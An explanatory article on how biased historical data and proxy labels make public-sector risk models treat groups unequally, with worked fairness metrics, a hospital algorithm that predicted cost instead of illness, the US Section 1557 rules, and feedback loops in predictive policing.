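# Biased data in AI systems for public decisions, and the trade-off between fairness and aggregate utility

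## How past records become decisions about people, and how unequal treatment is measured

Public bodies in many countries use statistical models, some of them called artificial intelligence (AI), to help decide whom to investigate, detain, treat or help. A tax office ranks returns for audit, a hospital ranks patients for extra attention, and a judge receives an estimate of how likely a defendant is to offend again. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Most such predictive systems work in broadly the same way. Someone gathers records of past cases, a computer program finds patterns associated with some outcome, and staff apply those patterns to people whose outcome nobody knows yet.

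The records come from an unequal past, so the patterns a system learns from them may repeat that inequality. Designers usually tune the system for a total, such as money saved, crimes prevented or years of life gained, and that total can rise while one group bears most of the mistakes. Research on these problems is called algorithmic fairness. Its starting point, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), is that a system can be highly accurate on average and still discriminate systematically against particular groups.

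### From old files to a flag

Imagine a city benefits office where some applications contain errors that would lead it to pay too much. It has too few investigators to check every application, so it decides to build a model that picks out the ones most worth checking.

The office starts by collecting old cases, but it knows the outcome only for applications that somebody investigated, and caseworkers did not choose those at random. If they distrusted foreign names, people with foreign names will be overrepresented in the records. *Bias and Fairness*, by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, describes the same problem in other services. Restaurant inspections that followed complaints are a poor guide to restaurants nobody complained about, and courts learn whether defendants reoffend only if a judge releases them. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that when Amsterdam built a welfare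 model of this kind, more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although city staff had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

People can also be missing from the data altogether. Galdon Clavell and Magaard audited a national child-welfare system in an unnamed Latin American country that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Its developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information about their parents, from the training data, but the system still scored them every month. Migrant children were probably scarce in the data too, since many had no national identity number, and the model rated citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Smaller clerical choices can also exclude people. Rodolfa and colleagues point out that a loading script that drops records with special characters can delete people whose names have accents.

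Better sampling would help with gaps like these, but not with what *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) calls historical bias, in which data accurately describe an unjust world. For example, applicants who left school early may in fact make more errors on a long form. An agency that uses a model to predict those errors accurately will then send investigators to people whom the school system had already failed.

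The next element is the label, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. The office wants to know whether an application is wrong, but its files record only whether a caseworker wrote it up as wrong. The two differ wherever caseworkers searched harder or judged more strictly. The written verdict is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for something else. Suresh and Guttag note that if the mistakes in a proxy fall at random, enough data will average them out. If they fall more heavily on one group, more data of the same kind will not correct them. In their example, one engineer has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague's model predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave them, and it rarely recommends women. Collecting many more records of women changes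 nothing, because the bias came from the raters.

The child-welfare audit describes a system built on a badly chosen label. Users understood the score as a child's risk of harm, but it predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families. The developers chose this label from the five they tested because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer severe violations of their rights without ever entering such a programme, because there is no place for them, a judge decides otherwise, or the case never reaches the agency. The system therefore directed caseworkers to the children who most resembled those in past caseloads, who were not necessarily the children in most danger.

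The office then chooses its inputs, such as income, household size, address and past dealings with the city. Leaving out nationality, sex and other protected characteristics, meaning traits on which the law restricts unequal treatment, is an obvious but weak precaution. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that many inputs that each correlate only faintly with sex can together identify it with high accuracy, so a model trained without the trait can reconstruct it from the rest. The developers of the child-welfare model deliberately excluded indigenous status, but the model still predicted higher risk for indigenous children, and the omission mainly made the disparity harder to monitor. The designers' choice of what to measure also matters. The same model used 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers.

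Leaving a trait out of a risk score can harm the group that the omission was meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates the risk that women pose. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) use this example in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* to argue that ignoring a trait does not in itself make a score fair, and they note that Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men for this reason.

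The next step is training, a search for the rule that best reproduces the labels from the inputs. The rule gives each application a risk score, usually an estimate of the probability that its label is "application wrong" (Y = 1), given all the applicant's recorded details (x): r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). A single rule can fit some people poorly. For example, irregular income may point to an undeclared job in one household and to ordinary agency work in another. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias and give a medical example: levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes.

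The office tests the model on cases it has kept back, but these come from the same files and have the same gaps. A model can also score well on a summary measure and still make many errors. The developers of the child-welfare model reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later separated from their family receives a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. When separation is as rare as 3 children in 1,000, most of those comparisons are easy. At the threshold in use, the model missed about one in four of the children whom the state separated from their families. The threshold selected the top 5% of scores, so for every 1,000 children there would be about 50 alerts, and only about two would concern a child who was later separated.

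A threshold is the score above which the system flags a case. Some agencies set it at a fixed probability. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which describes a free toolkit for auditing models, reports that public agencies more often have the staff to act on a set number of cases and take that many from the top of the list. A lower threshold catches more of the wrong applications but also sends investigators to more people who made no mistake. The makers of Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital system that warns of patients in decline, openly accepted this trade-off. In the sample that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe, the system predicted death for 31.2% of men, while 17.4% died. This kept missed cases at 5% to 6% but produced many false alarms.

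Finally, the investigators act on the flags, which some offices will weigh individually and others will treat as verdicts. A tool that its designers tested as an aid may end up determining decisions alone, which *ECHO* (2025) lists under deployment bias. The population also changes, for example when a recession brings in applicants unlike any in the files or a new rule alters which errors people make. The investigators' own work also becomes next year's training data. If they check one group more often, they will record more errors in it, the group will look riskier, and the retrained model will flag more of its members. In the child-welfare system, a child with a relative who had passed through the protection agency was almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction. The auditors allow that some of this may reflect real risk that runs in families, but a family that the agency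 once visited by mistake would have the same mark on its record.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the office applies its model to 2,000 people, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. Suppose also, for now, that a careful review later establishes which applications were wrong. In group A, 200 applications were wrong, and the model flagged 200 applications, 120 of them correctly. In group B, 400 were wrong, and the model flagged 400, 240 of them correctly. Each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model flagged their application and whether it was wrong. The table of these cells is called a confusion matrix.

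| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong application, flagged (true positive, TP) | 120 | 240 |
| Correct application, flagged (false positive, FP) | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong application, not flagged (false negative, FN) | 80 | 160 |
| Correct application, not flagged (true negative, TN) | 720 | 440 |

Nearly every measure of fairness between groups is a fraction built from these four counts. The measures differ in their denominators, which determine whose experience each one describes.

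| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group whose application is wrong | (TP + FN) / everyone | 20% | 40% |
| Flag rate: share of the group that the model flags | (TP + FP) / everyone | 20% | 40% |
| Recall: share of wrong applications that it flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate: share of wrong applications that it misses | FN / (TP + FN) | 40% | 40% |
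| Precision: share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that are mistaken | FP / (TP + FP) | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate: share of correct applications that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 26.7% |
| False positive share: mistaken flags as a share of the whole group | FP / everyone | 8% | 16% |
| False omission rate: share of unflagged applications that are wrong | FN / (FN + TN) | 10% | 26.7% |

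(The last row matches the false positive rate only because each group here happens to have as many false negatives as false positives.)

The head of the office can defend this model because it finds 60% of the wrong applications in each group, and 60% of its flags are correct in each group. But a resident of group B who filled in the form correctly can object that she was 2.7 times as likely to be investigated as a careful applicant in group A. Applications in group B are wrong twice as often, and when base rates differ, no imperfect model can equalise all three measures.

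Equal flag rates, called demographic or statistical parity, would not settle the disagreement either. To keep 600 flags in total, the office would have to flag 300 people in each group. Group A contains only 200 wrong applications, so even with a perfect model, the office would have to flag at least 100 people there whose applications were correct and pass over at least 100 wrong applications in group B.

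The most important measure to check depends partly on what a flag does to a person. When the action is punitive, Rodolfa and colleagues suggest looking first at false positives, because these harm people the agency should have left alone. False negatives come first when the action is assistive, because people who needed help received none. Auditors usually compare groups by dividing one group's rate by that of a reference group, and they commonly accept ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. The ratio for the office's false positive rates is 2.7. In the audit of Robot Laura, where a flag brings help, the most serious finding was that the rate of missed patients among women aged 18 to 39 was 1.43 times the reference group's. Alerts for these women were also less reliable, with a precision of 39.3%, compared with 67.9% for men of the same age.

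Corbett-Davies and Goel object to using any error rate to measure fairness. They argue that error rates depend at least as much on how risk is spread within a group as on how its members are treated. If 400 more people from group B apply to the benefits office, all with simple and correct forms that the model correctly does not flag, the group's false positive rate drops from 26.7% to 16% (160 out of 1,000), but the same 160 people are still wrongly investigated. A gap in error rates alone is therefore poor evidence that the office holds the groups to different standards.

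That is true, but the gap still describes a real burden on careful people in group B. The objection also depends on the base rates, which are calculated from the labels. If the review were not careful, 60 of the 240 "correct" flags in group B could be applications that a caseworker would have accepted in group A. The true precision for group B would then be 45%, while the office's own figures would still show 60%. Every measure in the table has this weakness. Rodolfa and colleagues warn that a model can look fair by the chosen metric, on the available sample and labels, and be unfair in use.

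### Scores, similar people and imagined worlds

The measures so far concern flags. The score behind the flag has a fairness measure of its own, calibration, which holds when a given score means the same probability in every group:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, group B), for every score s.

If 70% of the group A applications with a score of 0.7 turn out to be wrong, then 70% of the group B applications with that score should be wrong as well. Without this property, called calibration, a score would be hard to use, because an investigator would have to read it differently depending on the applicant's group. But a score can be calibrated and still ignore everything the office knows about individuals. Suppose 20% of group A's applications and 40% of group B's are wrong. The office could give everyone in group A a score of 0.2 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4, and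 the scores would be calibrated. With a threshold of 0.3, it would investigate everyone in group B and nobody in group A. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same argument with a bank that scores borrowers by postcode alone. Because it ignores income and credit history, the bank turns away creditworthy black applicants who live in districts where defaults are common. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood.

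Averages over groups can conceal arbitrary treatment of the people inside them, and that was the complaint from which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, set out. An office could flag exactly 20% of each group, choosing carefully in group A and drawing lots in group B. Flag rates would be equal, and careful applicants in group B would have every reason to be angry. Their alternative, individual fairness, requires an institution to treat similar people similarly:

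D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every two people x and y.

Here d(x, y) measures how different two people are with respect to the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision about x, and D measures the distance between two such sets of probabilities. If the only decisions are flag or no flag, D can be the difference in the chance of a flag. If d is 0.1 for two applicants and one has a 30% chance of a flag, the other's chance must be between 20% and 40%.

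An ordinary threshold breaks this condition because two applicants with almost identical files can fall on either side of it, making one certain to be investigated and the other certain not to be. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the classifier use chance, then search for the classifier that serves the institution best among all those that satisfy the condition. The condition alone is easy to satisfy, since treating everyone identically does so.

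The hard part of individual fairness is choosing d, the measure of how similar two applicants are. If the only evidence is biased records, d will be biased too. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying access to such a measure is among the most challenging aspects of their framework. They propose that a regulator or civil rights organisation might supply it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They also prove that individual fairness produces equal flag rates only when the two groups are already similar under d. The dispute about base rates therefore becomes a dispute about how to measure similarity.

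Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with an imagined version of the same person. A decision is fair, on this account, if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Write G for the group, X for the other recorded facts, and Ŷ(g) for the prediction that would result if the person's group were g. Then for a person with G = g and X = x, any other group g′ and any prediction y,

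P(Ŷ(g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(g′) = y | X = x, G = g).

To test whether a prediction would change if a person belonged to a different group, the analyst needs a causal model, a diagram with equations describing what influences what. The analyst first uses the recorded facts to infer the person's unrecorded background traits, such as how careful she is with forms. The analyst then changes her group in the model, recomputes everything the group influences, perhaps including her neighbourhood and job, and checks whether the prediction changes. The simplest way for a system to pass this test is to use only information that group membership does not affect.

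Their example of the red car shows how this differs from leaving the trait out. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one ethnic group like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone therefore overcharges the group. If it also uses ethnicity, it can, in a simple linear model, separate the taste for red from the aggression and charge everyone correctly.

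Real offices must assume the diagram, and another analyst may assume a different one. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that someone must first choose which imagined worlds count and which of them are closest to ours. The definition does not settle, for example, whether a claimant would have had the same career break if she had been born a man. Researchers also disagree about whether the counterfactual definition adds anything to a requirement of equal flag rates. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies the counterfactual definition also has equal flag rates, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal flag rates satisfy the definition. If Rosenblatt is right, a benefits office that adopted the counterfactual definition would be back at 300 flags in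 each group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

### What a total adds up

The office set out to save money, not to improve any of these measures. *Classification* sets out the standard method for turning such a goal into a calculation. The model builder assigns a cost to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix and looks for the rule with the lowest expected cost over the whole population. Minimizing this cost is equivalent to maximizing aggregate utility, which is the total benefit minus the total cost across everyone, regardless of who gains or loses.

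Say that an investigation costs the office €500 and that catching a wrong application saves €2,000. Investigating an application that has a probability p of being wrong then brings in 2,000p − 500 euros on average, which is positive when p is above 25%. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the general formula for the best threshold:

t = (b₀₀ + c₁₀) / (b₀₀ + b₁₁ + c₀₁ + c₁₀).

The b terms are the benefits of right decisions, b₀₀ for leaving a correct application alone and b₁₁ for catching a wrong one. The c terms are the costs of mistakes, c₀₁ for missing a wrong application and c₁₀ for investigating a correct one. For the office, b₁₁ is €1,500, c₁₀ is €500, and the other two are zero, so t is 25%.

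The best threshold depends on whose costs are counted. A mistaken investigation also harms the applicant, who loses days of work, is paid late and worries a good deal. Valuing that harm at €300 raises the best threshold to about 35%, so the office should investigate fewer people even though its model and data are unchanged.

Even when the applicants' costs are included, the total does not depend on which applicants bear them. The 600 flags in the example save 360 × €2,000, cost 600 × €500 in staff time and cost careful applicants 240 × €300, which leaves €348,000. At present, 80 of the 240 mistaken investigations fall on group A and 160 on group B. If all 240 fell on group B and the number of correct flags stayed the same, the total would still be €348,000, so optimising for the total does not favour either distribution.

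Maximising total utility still has a serious defence. If scores are accurate and mistakes harm everyone equally, a single threshold yields the largest total and holds every applicant to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that where most of the costs and benefits fall on a group's own members, the threshold that is best for the total is also best for each group separately. They acknowledge that these arguments depend on conditions that may not hold. A late payment hurts a household without savings more than one with savings, an agency short of staff must choose whom to serve first, and decisions about one person can affect others. In a benefits office, the savings go to taxpayers while the mistakes harm applicants, which is rather far from the case where costs and benefits fall mostly on the same group.

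An office that cares about distribution can keep the total as its goal and add a limit, for instance that false positive rates must not differ between groups by more than a few points. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that under several such limits the best rule is still a threshold on the risk score, though the threshold generally differs by group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends this result to a broad class of fairness measures based on how well people in each group fare. It also shows that the best available compromise sometimes selects people with lower probabilities over people with higher ones from the same group, which satisfies the group measure but disadvantages individuals within the group.

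The office can instead stop trying to maximize total utility. Ferrara describes a "maxmin" rule in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should work to the advantage of the worst-off. Under this rule, an institution distributes the chances of a good outcome so that nobody's chance could improve without lowering that of someone no better off. This generally lowers total utility.

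### Direct and indirect discrimination

Equality law has its own terms, which predate these formulas. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. For example, an office would be discriminating directly if it set a lower threshold for foreign nationals because of their nationality. The nearest American term is disparate treatment.

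Indirect discrimination occurs, even without such a motive, when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the body applying the rule cannot justify it. This might happen if the office flagged every form with spelling mistakes. The nearest American term, disparate impact, also covers only unjustified disparities.

Under the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, British public bodies must also have due regard to equality when they act. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that this duty does not apply to private lenders. A city that scores benefit applicants must therefore consider the effects on equality in a way that a bank scoring borrowers need not. Legal and mathematical ideas of fairness can also conflict. Setting a separate threshold for each group is often the way to equalise error rates with the least loss of aggregate utility, but on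 its face it treats two people with the same score differently because of their group.

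## A US hospital programme that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that health systems across the United States used to choose patients for extra care. Vendors usually keep such products secret, but the researchers had the score's inputs, label and output, as well as the later medical records of the people it ranked, so they could trace an unequal result to its cause.

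Hospitals used the score to help choose patients for a "high-risk care management" programme. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. The programme gave patients with complex needs a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. This care is expensive, so hospitals ration it. Ideally they would choose the patients whose health the programme would improve most, but that requires knowing how each person would fare with and without it. Health systems instead assumed that the sickest patients would gain most, so they had to predict who those patients would be.

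Each year the algorithm predicted a patient's total medical spending in the coming year from their insurance claims for the year before. It used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a score was above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the case to the patient's own doctor, with a prompt to consider enrolment.

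Future cost seemed a reasonable label. Claims data record every insured patient's spending in a single unit, while illness has no single measure. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, and the programme aimed partly to save money. This vendor was not unusual. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Calibrated for cost

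The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. At any given score, the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their laboratory results were also worse. The difference in blood pressure was large enough to imply a 7.6% higher death rate, and the difference in HbA1c, the diabetes measure, was large enough to imply a 30% higher death rate.

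Yet the score predicted cost, as its makers had intended. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who tested whether the score was calibrated to cost would have passed the algorithm.

Both findings hold because the hospital system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other causes, including problems with transport, work and child care that make appointments hard to keep, patients' distrust, and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more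 preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

Invented round numbers make the mechanism plain. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient and $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient. A perfect forecast of $8,000 then describes a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. In symbols, with R for the score,

E[cost | R, Black] = E[cost | R, white], but E[illness | R, Black] > E[illness | R, white].

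Predicting cost more accurately would not close the second gap, because spending reflects who goes without care, and a more accurate model would reproduce that pattern more closely.

To estimate how many places the bias affected, the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on illness that the hospital recorded only after it had issued the scores, so the often-quoted 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve.

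### Retraining on other labels

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in their label. They excluded race from the inputs and tested the models on a third of the data, which they had held back from training. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

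| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top-ranked group. The effect on aggregate utility depends on how utility is measured. By total spending, the illness model does 27% worse than the cost model, since its top group accounts for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%. By chronic conditions, it does 41% better. A hospital that judged both models by spending would therefore have concluded that the fairer model greatly reduced utility.

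Human review corrected little of this bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment at the same rate within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance, according to the study's test. Ranking patients by predicted illness alone would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The vendor repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the vendor then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers also offered other organisations free help removing bias from health algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, a publication of the NIHCM Foundation,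 which funded the study.

A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for illness. A condition enters the records only after a diagnosis, and people who struggle to see a doctor will have fewer diagnoses. If that affected Black patients more, the true gap was wider than the study could measure.

### Fairness corrections when the label is biased

The hospital researchers had a second measure of need, but many agencies have only the flawed label. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that under some conditions a fairness constraint can make up for the flaw, and that the constrained model then predicts the true labels more accurately than an unconstrained one.

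In the model, group A's records are accurate, but the records of a disadvantaged group B show a fraction ν of its true positives as negatives. Each group has a best possible rule, given what is known about its members. The two rules select the same share of each group, and each is wrong with probability η.

In a hypothetical example, a programme for people who need help chooses from 800 people in group A and 200 in group B. The best rule selects a quarter of each group, η is 20%, and the records miss half of the need in group B.

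| People who need help | Group A | Group B, in truth | Group B, in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among those the best rule selects | 160 of 200 | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Among those it passes over | 120 of 600 | 30 of 150 | 15 of 150 |
| Recall of the best rule | 57% | 57% | 57% |

A program that minimises errors against these records will select nobody in group B, because even among the 50 likeliest candidates, most appear not to need help. Measured against the records, selecting nobody makes 35 mistakes in group B, compared with 45 for the best rule. Measured against actual need, it makes 70 mistakes, compared with 40 for the best rule.

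Now suppose the developer requires equal recall in both groups, known as equal opportunity, and checks it on the same flawed records. Selecting nobody in group B gives a recall of zero, which group A would have to match, adding 120 errors there. The best rule passes the check because the records miss need at the same rate everywhere, so its recall stays at 57%. The search therefore chooses the best rule. The fairness requirement appears to add ten mistakes when measured against the records, but it actually prevents 30.

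If hidden need is the only fault in the data and r is group B's share of the population, the method works whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

The first term is the effect of group A's accurate records, and the second is the effect of group B's faulty ones. When group B makes up at most a third of the population, the condition holds for every η below 25%, regardless of how much need is missing from the records.

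Other fairness measures work less well. If the developer also required equal false positive rates, they would reject the best rule, because its actual rate is 7.7% in both groups but the records would show 18% for group B. Requiring equal flag rates fails when the data omit some of group B's true positives altogether. Blum and Stangl also consider giving group B's recorded positives more weight, which corrects for either mislabelled or omitted positives but can fail when the data have both faults.

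Wick and colleagues made a similar case by experiment in *Unlocking Fairness*. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), they added increasing amounts of bias to a dataset and argued that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is a false notion. They also acknowledged that all but one of their fairness methods failed when the bias lay in who was included in the data rather than how they were labelled.

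The theorem assumes that the groups have equal base rates, that the best rules are equally accurate, and that the hidden need is scattered at random through group B. Blum and Stangl concede that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to any distribution of data, but still requires that the most accurate rule available already be fair.

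If the groups really differ, the same correction does harm. Suppose the records in the example are right and only 35 people in group B need help. Selecting nobody in that group is then the most accurate choice, and requiring equal recall adds ten real mistakes. The files are identical in both cases, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as the blood tests in the hospital study, to determine which case is true. Courts that use rearrest as the label for reoffending have the same problem but no equivalent of a blood test to settle it. Estimates of how much equal treatment reduces aggregate utility in other public programmes also depend on how reliable their labels are.

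Black patients at the hospital averaged 1.90 active chronic conditions, and white patients averaged 1.20. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those the score selected automatically, so the algorithm picked them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor checking for demographic parity would have thought that the score favoured Black patients, and enforcing parity would have given them fewer places in the programme.

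### The American rule on decision tools

The law has changed since 2019. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals, insurers and other covered bodies must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use any of these traits as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The deadline was 1 May 2025. By then, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, HHS had been reorganised and online compliance resources had been removed, which made the department's enforcement plans less clear.

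The rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software, but only where a tool is used for clinical decisions that affect patient care, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. A score that prompts a doctor to consider a patient for a care programme probably qualifies. Many other tools do not, as the National Health Law Program points out in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*. The duty to search is also poorly suited to the 2019 case. A search would have identified that algorithm because its inputs included age and sex, but its racial bias came from the label.

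The provision on decision tools was still in force in 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) does not list the provision on decision tools among those affected. In June HHS said it would keep enforcing the rule's protections on race, age and disability.

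A July 2026 change in how HHS applies Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 may matter more. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, and HHS's regulations had long applied it to unintended effects as well as deliberate acts. HHS ended this disparate-impact liability and now considers statistical disparities only as evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, counts Section 1557 among the later laws that adopted Title VI's disparate-impact model, so the change may also weaken disparate-impact claims under Section 1557. A challenge to an algorithm like the 2019 one would have to rely on such claims, because its makers had left race out and nobody accused them of intending the result.

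*HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that HHS no longer requires vendors to supply "model cards", standard descriptions of how a predictive tool works and its risks. A hospital that wants to know whether a score predicts illness or spending may now have to ask the vendor or run the comparison itself.

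## Predictive policing and data that depend on earlier patrols

The hospital researchers could check a spending score against blood tests, but police forces rarely have an independent measure of crime. Police records depend partly on where forces have already sent officers, so a force that uses those records to plan its next patrols can end up confirming its own past choices.

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime will happen, not who will commit it. The software divides a city into small squares, estimates a crime rate for each, and marks the highest for extra patrols. PredPol, an American product that several researchers have examined, adapted its method from models of earthquake aftershocks. It calculates the rate in square r at time t as

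λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over earlier recorded crimes in that square, at times tᵢ. The background rate μᵣ is the square's usual level. Each recorded crime then raises the rate by an amount that depends on θ, and the rise fades at a speed set by ω, so a burglary last night counts for more than one last month. The only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes, and PredPol's founders called the system race-neutral for that reason.

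### Records of where police looked

The label in such a system is a recorded crime, which is a proxy for crime. This creates selection bias, because offences that nobody reports and no officer sees are not recorded. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives an example from New York. After the police began to enforce minor offences strictly, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, with the highest proportion in mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Marijuana smoking in public probably did not grow twentyfold, so much of the rise was probably due to stricter enforcement. Fraud models that learn from past investigations have the same weakness.

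To measure this bias, Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, needed crime data that did not come from the police. They chose drug offences in Oakland, California, because a national health survey asks people about their drug use. They combined the survey's 2011 results with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's census figures, to estimate how many drug users lived in each 150-by-150-metre square. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

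They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. Black residents would have received targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the gap, although it could in the benefits office.

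The comparison assumes that people commit drug offences near home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum defends this assumption by saying that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors. Where people live is a less reliable guide to where they deal drugs. Lum also explains that the data included drug incidents that led to no arrest, although the article often refers to arrests.

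In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed those extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime between targeted squares and other squares widened. Because the 20% was an assumption, the run shows how the gap can widen but doesn't measure the size of the effect in any real city.

### Two districts and an urn

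Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the mechanism mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, one officer visits either district A or district B each day. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball to choose the district, then puts it back. If the visit uncovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

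Suppose the districts have equal crime, but the files hold two crimes from A and one from B. The officer then goes to A with probability 2/3. If the next discovery comes from A, the records stand at 3 to 1, and A's share of patrols rises to 75%. If it comes from B, they stand at 2 to 2, and A's share falls to 50%. Two-thirds of discoveries come from A, simply because the officer is usually there, so A's expected share is

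2/3 × 75% + 1/3 × 50% = 66.7%,

exactly where it started. Nothing pulls the patrols back towards an even split.

As records accumulate, each new one changes A's share of patrols less, and the share settles at a value that depends on chance. That value follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the numbers of starting records, here Beta(2, 1). A ends up with more than half of the patrols 75% of the time and more than 90% of them 19% of the time. Its share settles near the correct value, between 45% and 55%, only 10% of the time. With more starting records, chance matters less and the patrol split stays closer to the original imbalance. The two regions of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime began with 609 and 379 incidents. If they had equal crime, the first would keep about 62% of the patrols indefinitely.

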